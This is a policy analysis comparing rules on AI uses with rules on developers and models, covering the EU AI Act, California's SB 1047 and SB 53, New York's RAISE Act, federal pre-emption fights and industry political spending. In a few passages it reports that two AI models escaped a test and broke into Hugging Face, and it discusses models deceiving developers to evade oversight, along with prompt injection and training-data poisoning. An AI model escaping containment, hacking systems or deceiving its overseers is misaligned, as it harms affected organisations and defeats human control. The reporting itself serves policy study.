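Anthropic had little chance to lobby against the export control letter of June 2026, because it arrived without warning and took effect at once. Legislation takes months or years, which has given AI companies time to lobby. In Brussels in 2023, in California in 2024, and in both Europe and the United States since 2025, some of them have argued that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave models and their developers mostly alone. The asset managers had made much the same argument about funds, but they were united, whereas AI developers have lobbied both for and against rules on developers and models.

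### The fight over foundation models in Brussels

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, was almost entirely activity-based. It put strict duties on uses such as screening job applicants and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the lack of such rules look like a gap, since one model could now power thousands of products. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of all "foundation models", then the usual name for large general-purpose models.

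American companies had already lobbied against EU rules aimed at models. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and that the danger lay in particular uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. Yet in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI had mainly future models in mind for licences, while the EU's duties would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling.

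The most effective opposition was European. Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, argued that the EU's AI Act should regulate products, not the models underneath them. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Germany also had a model developer, Aleph Alpha. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, had signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's text would make Europe less competitive.

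By late October negotiators were close to a compromise that reserved the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy rejected it on 10 November, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The governments reasoned that the risk came from applications of AI and not from the technology. This argument is very close to BlackRock's case for regulating products and activities.

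BlackRock could also argue that its clients owned the assets and made the big decisions. That argument applies poorly to AI developers, because a business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it or repair its faults. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, therefore wanted duties placed on the large model developers. Otherwise, its members might have been held responsible for problems they could not fix.

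The three governments also had less power to block than a single member of the FSB. In the EU, stopping a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the population but still needed a fourth country. Blocking the deal would also have put the whole AI Act at risk a few months before a European election, which none of them seemed to want.

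Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, although open models get some exemptions. Developers of models in the systemic risk category have heavier duties. The deal also kept the codes, but as a way to show compliance with the law, not as a substitute for it. The systemic risk threshold of 10^25 operations was high enough at the time to exclude Mistral's models and cover perhaps only a few American ones, such as GPT-4.

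Mistral's supporters had presented lighter rules as a way to keep Europe independent of American technology companies. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it. The announcement annoyed several members of the European Parliament.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Most of the leading American developers are based in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to a disaster, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

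OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. They said it would discourage companies from sharing open models, since a developer cannot control what others do with a downloaded model. OpenAI added that the federal government should set rules on national security. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, compared the bill to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible because someone might use the motor in a bomb.

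The VoxEU critique asked what investors in funds would do if they owned the assets directly. A good test of Ng's comparison is to ask, similarly, whether an attacker could have done the same damage without the model. A bomb-maker can buy a motor anywhere, but if a model can find software flaws that only a few experts could find on their own, its developer has added to the danger.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, Elon Musk, the actors' union, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. In July, Anthropic asked for changes to the bill. Legislators then dropped plans for a new regulator and limited the state's power to sue over harm that had not yet happened. In August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was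 not certain of this.

The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, so the opponents concentrated on Newsom, who vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he wrote that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them.

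The first objection applies the "size is not risk" argument to AI. BlackRock could name funds in risky markets that fell far below the FSB's threshold. Newsom had no comparable example in 2024, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold, which supports his objection. A state agency could not have changed that threshold before January 2027.

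The cost test would also have weakened over time. If training a model cost $120 million in 2025 and the price of computing fell by 30% a year, an identical training run would cost $84 million in 2026. The test would have covered only the first model, even though the two would be equally capable.

These are good reasons to want a better threshold, but odd reasons to veto the bill. A law that also caught small, dangerous models would have covered more developers, which Google and Meta presumably did not want. Newsom's second objection is weaker. The bill mostly required developers to test and secure a model against catastrophic misuse, and a customer using the model to summarise emails would not have added to those duties.

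Unlike the FSB, California returned to the subject. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that was based mainly on disclosure and had Anthropic's support. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the more comprehensive of the two.

### The EU's code and the delay to the rules on uses

The code of practice that came out of the 2023 compromise was published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code.

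Mistral's chief executive had also just joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main remaining duties, those on high-risk uses and on general-purpose models. The Commission at first refused, but in November 2025 it proposed amendments. Lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later but kept the duties on model developers on schedule.

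The EU delayed the kind of rule that opponents of model regulation had said they preferred, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Many of the companies asking for a pause used AI more than they developed it, and had never promised to welcome rules on uses. Still, fund managers had behaved similarly when they opposed compulsory swing pricing.

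### The push to override state laws

In the United States, AI developers' main aim since 2025 has been pre-emption, using a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Google and OpenAI brought up state laws in their comments on the White House's AI action plan, according to the technology news site TechTarget. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

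The ban would have applied to state rules on uses of AI as well as rules on models, and the House offered almost nothing in exchange. It is therefore hard to describe the ban as an attempt to replace one kind of regulation with the other.

President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that broadly encourages Congress to pre-empt those laws. The framework does not bind Congress, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, but it indicates which bills the president is likely to support.

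Delay helped the asset managers, but it works against AI companies that want Congress to pre-empt state laws, because until Congress acts, those laws stay in force and more states can pass their own. Winning a majority in both chambers is much harder than persuading a few regulators to hold back, which may explain why so much of the industry's money has gone into elections.

### Rival political committees

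AI developers, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry by late September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help friendly candidates and punish critics.

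The AI industry built two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First calls for stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

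The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that, or 42%, was spent for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one of its critics out of Congress without obviously gaining an ally.

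After that, both networks became more careful. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become, largely because of data centres and fears about jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

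According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races over the whole election cycle. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and ended with just over $20 million. In the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either network lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The industry's spending may discourage legislation even when it fails to win elections. A legislator who watched Bores face $8 million in hostile advertising may hesitate to write an AI bill, and election results would not show that. But the industry's opponents also have money, much of it from inside the industry, whereas an official who stood up to BlackRock in 2015 could not count on Vanguard for support.

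### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would accept

In June 2026, three leading developers published plans for federal rules on companies like themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* came first, followed by Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. All three plans take a largely entity-based approach to the most advanced ("frontier") models, but they differ on who could stop a release and what would happen to state laws.

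| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers, with no numeric threshold | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development | Any company that has developed a frontier model, with 10^26 operations as a temporary test |
| Who checks | A federal testing centre before release, plus yearly outside audits | Independent evaluators, who publish their reviews | Outside auditors, who report confidentially to an industry-funded regulator |
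| Can anyone stop a release? | The testing centre cannot | The government can block or deter it | Not spelled out |
| State laws | Overridden on the same frontier safety risks | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as this plan | Not spelled out, but the federal government should lead on national security |

OpenAI's plan would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. For example, if five companies each submitted a model in the same month and CAISI had the staff to finish only two evaluations in time, the other three models could be released without a completed evaluation.

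Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Khan also worries that if Congress preempts state laws first, developers could be under neither set of rules for some time. Congress can preempt those laws in a day, but developing reliable tests and training enough auditors will take years.

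OpenAI's plan has another gap. It would require developers to report serious safety incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, this would exclude cases like July's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The plan does call for outside experts to assess how developers use powerful models internally, so officials might eventually hear about such problems, but not necessarily when they happen.

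Anthropic's plan goes furthest. It would add fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations, and would require regular public reports on the risks from the company's models. But it covers only four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. States could still make their own rules on matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

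Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The revenue and spending test partly answers that accusation, because it would exempt most start-ups. But a growing company would still face the full cost of the rules when it crossed the threshold, a problem Khan also sees in OpenAI's plan.

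Google's position is the closest to that of the asset managers. It calls a count of operations "insufficient" as a definition of a frontier model, because such a count includes some harmless models and misses some risky ones. For ordinary products such as chatbots, it wants government to regulate "outputs, not inputs" and mostly rely on existing law. The managers concluded that no firm should be singled out, but Google wants models tested for capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and binding rules for any company whose model has them. This resembles the narrower plan the FSB could have adopted for highly leveraged funds.

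These companies have more reason to accept new duties than asset managers did. Designation would have imposed costs on BlackRock and given it almost nothing in return, while a federal law could spare AI developers from dealing with many different state laws. Most of them also already do some of what they propose, including publishing safety frameworks. But *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, says that all three have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

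OpenAI's position on state laws has also changed. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 partly because California was acting alone. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, now praises California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws, which he thinks can create a national standard in practice until Congress writes one. He wants other states to copy the same core elements and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president is helping to fund a network that wants those state laws overridden. OpenAI also eventually wants them overridden, but only once a federal law replaces them.

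### The bargain in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to write such a law. Their draft Great American AI Act combined duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Lehane called the work "a productive step forward".

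On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues, three members from each party in all, introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A company that defied an order for 18 days, as long as the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted, could owe $180 million for a single violation.

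This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The Commerce Secretary could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose, although he might still send one and give a different reason, such as the risk of foreign spying. Developers would have to accept that the government can stop them. In exchange, they would get a hearing and a judge, and states could not impose new duties on them over catastrophic risks from frontier models.

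ARI would accept pre-emption only if the federal standards were mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government, and Anthropic's condition is similar. For both, a bill that combined pre-emption with weak duties would be worse than no bill, whereas Leading the Future's donors might well be happy with it. A coalition for "a federal framework" can easily split once someone has to specify what the framework requires.

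None of this had become law by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached a full House vote by 17 September. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. For now, the main American laws that put safety duties on frontier developers are state laws.

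## Whether rules on AI uses can replace rules on developers and models

Many opponents of SB 1047 and of the EU's rules on models wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead. Rules on uses can prevent harms that developer rules would miss, and they apply no matter who built the model. But they depend on users being able and willing to follow them, so they work badly when the developer has not released the model, when the user is a criminal, or when thousands of firms rely on the same model.

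### Two meanings of "activity"

In AI, the "activity" in an activity-based rule can mean what customers do with a model or what its developer does. A hospital might use a model to read scans, an employer to screen job applicants, or a security company to find flaws in software. The developer's activities include training models, using them for its own work and protecting their weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

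Rules on customers' activities resemble the FSB's 2017 recommendations on funds, because they cover many organisations and single out none. Rules on developers' activities can be worded just as generally, but very few companies train the most advanced models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number at five to ten in the United States. A rule for anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations names no company, but people in the industry could easily list most of the companies it covers.

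Such a rule is therefore close to entity-based regulation, and the companies have much the same reason to fight it. It differs from discretionary designation because it covers companies based on a numerical threshold, and they have no official finding to dispute. The drawback is that the rule works well only if the threshold is well chosen.

The two meanings also matter for lobbying. BlackRock asked for rules that would bind it and its competitors, but an AI developer that asks for rules on uses is mostly asking for rules that would bind its customers.

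### The case for covering large developers

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office and now works at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies that spend heavily on advanced AI. They first argue that training compute has weaknesses as a trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it spends more computing time before answering. That computing happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold.

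*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) explains that a compute threshold can easily stop tracking the danger it was meant to measure, because compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, and those abilities are a proxy for its risk.

Compute is also becoming harder to count. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used in these cases should count, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. States could answer differently, and developers would have a reason to prefer answers that kept them below the threshold.

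A law could instead use dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation. But then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them, a bad incentive when the public depends on developers' own tests for much of what it knows. Some dangerous traits may also appear during training, when they are especially hard to measure.

The argument is most persuasive about risks that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage their company's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose one is very good at acting on its own but has no access to dangerous biological data, while a weaker one has learned it. A regulator who checked each model separately might approve both.

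Neither author thinks rules on uses can solve these problems. If a model acquires a tendency to deceive during training, a customer cannot find or fix that tendency, and may be the person deceived.

They prefer to regulate companies partly because companies change more slowly than their models. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after shipping it. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general models in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

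The duties could range from publishing information to constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants, and the paper does not choose among them. One advantage of applying them to the company is that it could report regularly on new abilities and risks in all its systems, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

### Who might escape

A spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks from less advanced systems. But they argue that the leading developers would still need rules, because new dangers would probably appear among them first. That is a good reason to have such rules, but they would not cover other developers.

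The threshold could at least provide early warning. Suppose the first company to build a model with some dangerous ability spends $1.5 billion, and three years later a start-up can match that model for $50 million. The law would cover only the first company, but hospitals, banks and software makers would have up to three years to prepare, using what the government learned from that company.

BlackRock's objection that size is a poor measure of risk also applies to AI, but less strongly, because the riskiest funds were often small, whereas the most capable AI models have mostly come from companies that spend a great deal. A spending test would also have covered Anthropic in 2026, however little compute each of its models used. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects many more companies to produce leading models if progress stops depending on enormous training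 runs. Spending would then be a worse measure of risk.

Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. After a series of workshops in 2023, the policy researchers Toner and Fist compared compute thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI company could similarly divide its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious because there are so few leading developers.

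Accounting could be a harder problem. Suppose a company buys $900 million of chips that will last three years and spends $500 million on research. If the full cost of the chips counts this year, its spending is $1.4 billion and the law covers it. If the company spreads that cost over three years, this year's total is $800 million and the law does not cover it. The authors criticise a similar ambiguity in compute thresholds. It would matter less here in practice, though, because the largest developers spend far more than $1 billion and the law would cover them either way.

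### The case for rules on uses

A rule on how AI is used applies no matter who built the model. If a lender must be able to explain why it refused a loan, it has that duty whether it used OpenAI's newest model, a free downloaded model or a simple formula. The developer cannot help its customers escape the rule by staying small, moving abroad or training with less compute.

The harm from a model also depends on where people use it. A mistake in a summary of someone's emails is usually a nuisance, but the same mistake in a prescription could kill a patient. Medical and financial regulators already understand their own industries. Caputo notes that rules for the most advanced models often supplement rules for particular industries, so industry regulators can concentrate on what they know best. Toner and Fist point out that harms such as discrimination and disinformation do not come mainly from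 the most advanced models, so rules aimed only at those models would do little about them.

Rules on uses also restrict research less. A developer can train and test a model without a licence or a safety plan, and regulation begins only when someone puts the model to a risky use. This is an advantage while the dangers remain uncertain, because a rule that stops an experiment also prevents people from learning what it might have shown.

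Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules on uses would be a lighter burden overall. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. Some businesses might have decided not to use AI, and developers would have lost those customers.

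That criticism of HB 1709 is fair, but a legislature could write a narrower law covering only the final decision to reject an applicant. The two authors accept that assessments might be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims.

A more serious difficulty, familiar from finance, is predicting which uses will be dangerous, because people keep finding new uses for general models. Customers also cannot check for every problem. A small firm can test whether its hiring tool rejects too many older applicants, but it probably cannot tell whether someone tampered with the model's training data.

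### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act combine a test for models with a test for companies. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train one is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same definitions.

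Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model it releases, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- explain in the framework how they protect the weights of unreleased models
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model
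- send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

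Each company writes its own framework. It breaks the law if it ignores its promises, but it may be able to comply by promising little. ARI objects that nothing guarantees the frameworks are adequate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence for future policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and governments checking what they say. California has since added standards for independent audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law on frontier developers, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

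Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and signed them on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

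The two states' rules still differ in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. New York also requires large developers to register, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will administer it. Registration had opened by mid-November, when the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

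New York's office will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. The FSB never managed to produce a comparable public list of important funds with extra duties. New York can publish one because a company belongs on it if it meets two numeric tests, so officials do not have to show that the company is dangerous.

The three invented developers below show how much depends on the tests. The last column assumes that they offer their models in the EU.

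| Developer | SB 53 and RAISE | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | EU presumption of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $3 billion a year on AI research and earns $2 billion; largest model used 8×10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Spends $1.5 billion and earns nothing yet; largest model used 2×10^26 | Basic duties, with no fines | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up that spends $100 million and earns $40 million; gives away a model that used 6×10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

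The developer with no revenue has the largest model of the three, yet the states treat it as a small company because it has not sold anything. ARI's proposed federal law avoids this by using spending instead of revenue. It would cover a company that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But that test would still miss the developer that spends $3 billion.

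Under the state laws, compute also determines which of a qualifying company's models are covered. A large developer's framework and risk reports have to cover only its frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the compute threshold, so these duties would not apply to them unless the company included them voluntarily. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

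### Europe's rules on models came first

The EU AI Act has separate rules for uses and for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, was due to take effect in December 2026. The Act allows "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring borrowers, but imposes extra duties on them.

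Those extra duties were supposed to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as planned.

Suppose that in early 2027 an employer in Paris ranks job applicants with a tool built on a general-purpose model. The model's developer must already document the model. The employer and the company that sells the tool do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to them.

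The delay weakens the claim that rules on uses are the simpler option, though it does not mean they are a bad idea. Rules for a small number of model developers were easier to start on time than rules that needed technical standards for many kinds of products and workplaces.

### A model that never leaves its developer

A developer might use its most powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model could write the developer's software, run its experiments or trade on financial markets. Rules for customers would not apply, because there would be none. A rule on hacking might cover the developer as a user, but it would be hard to apply if nobody at the company had told the model to break into anything.

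SB 53 and RAISE cover developers' internal use of their models. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state, normally every three months. If it starts using a new model on 2 January, the state might not hear about the risks until the end of March. The developer can set a different schedule in California if the schedule is reasonable, and in New York if the state office agrees to it.

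In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which became an early trial of California's law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for an incident report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or injury, and other harm only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

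Deception can count without any injury, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and clearly increases catastrophic risk by doing so. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt. New York uses the same definitions, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference. This is a serious weakness in laws meant to gather evidence, because a near miss can reveal a lot about what might go wrong next time.

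Of the two kinds of rules, still only developer rules can address this hazard before anyone is hurt, but they would have to be stronger. ARI's plan would apply the same safety standards to internal and public use. A standing team of federal examiners would check developers' practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI had automated their own research, and would disclose major changes within four business days. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the states mostly read what the company sends them and cannot order it to stop using a model.

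### A dangerous model anyone can download

The start-up in the table gives away its model's weights. A criminal could download them, remove the safeguards and use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

Neither state's law would have required the start-up to do anything, because its model used too little compute. California's legislature foresaw this gap and included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that another law may then be needed. The $1 billion spending test would not cover the start-up either.

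The EU's rules would apply to the start-up if it offered the model there, because the 6×10^25 operations used to train it exceed the EU's threshold. The start-up would have to assess and reduce the risks, and giving the model away would not exempt it. But the rules help only before the release. The Commission could later order the start-up to withdraw the model, but that would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

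Rules on uses would apply at any time to lawful users of the model, including a hospital that downloaded it to read scans. They would do little to stop the attacker, who is already breaking the law by hacking. In most cases, the police can act only after the attack, and only if they can find the person responsible. Governments could restrict who may possess powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

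Other rules might help more. Governments could require hospitals and power companies to fix software flaws quickly, which would protect them whichever model an attacker used. The two authors favour heavy investment in this kind of protection. Toner and Fist suggested requiring data centres to check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing power. These checks could expose someone running thousands of copies of a model at once, but they would miss an attacker with a few machines at home.

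### One model behind thousands of firms

In the fund industry, many firms could sell the same assets at once without any single firm being responsible. AI could cause a similar collapse centred on one company if thousands of firms rely on that company's model.

Suppose 1,000 firms process invoices with AI, and each firm's system has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the systems are independent, about one firm has a failure each day and the others can help its customers. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, nothing happens on most days, but about once in 1,000 days every firm fails together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases:

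average failures per day = 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

A regulator who inspected the firms one at a time would find the same small risk at each and could miss the danger entirely.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several ways a widely used model could fail. An attacker might hide instructions on web pages that the model reads, or plant messages in its training data that make it malfunction later. These failures would not require the model to have dangerous abilities, so tests for skill at hacking or biology would not reveal the problem.

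SB 53 and RAISE mostly don't cover this hazard either. They count damage above $1 billion as catastrophic only if the model helps create certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades human control. If a faulty update made a model misread invoices and cost businesses $3 billion, none of these conditions would clearly apply.

The EU's model rules fit better, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach and can spread through products built on it. The Commission can consider the number of business users when designating a model. These rules could require the developer to test for such failures and protect the model before it fails. But the definition also ties the risk to the model's advanced capabilities, so a provider might argue that an ordinary malfunction does not count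 as a systemic risk.

Rules on uses could require firms that provide important services to keep a backup and practise switching to it. The backup would be useless if it ran on the same model under another brand, so firms would also need to know which model each supplier used. Even then, no firm could see how many others depended on the same model.

EU financial law already combines the two approaches for technology suppliers. Since January 2025, banks have had to plan for the failure of important suppliers, and European regulators can designate suppliers that are critical to the financial system. Under a similar arrangement for AI, customers could keep working after a model failed, and its developer would have a duty to make that failure less likely.
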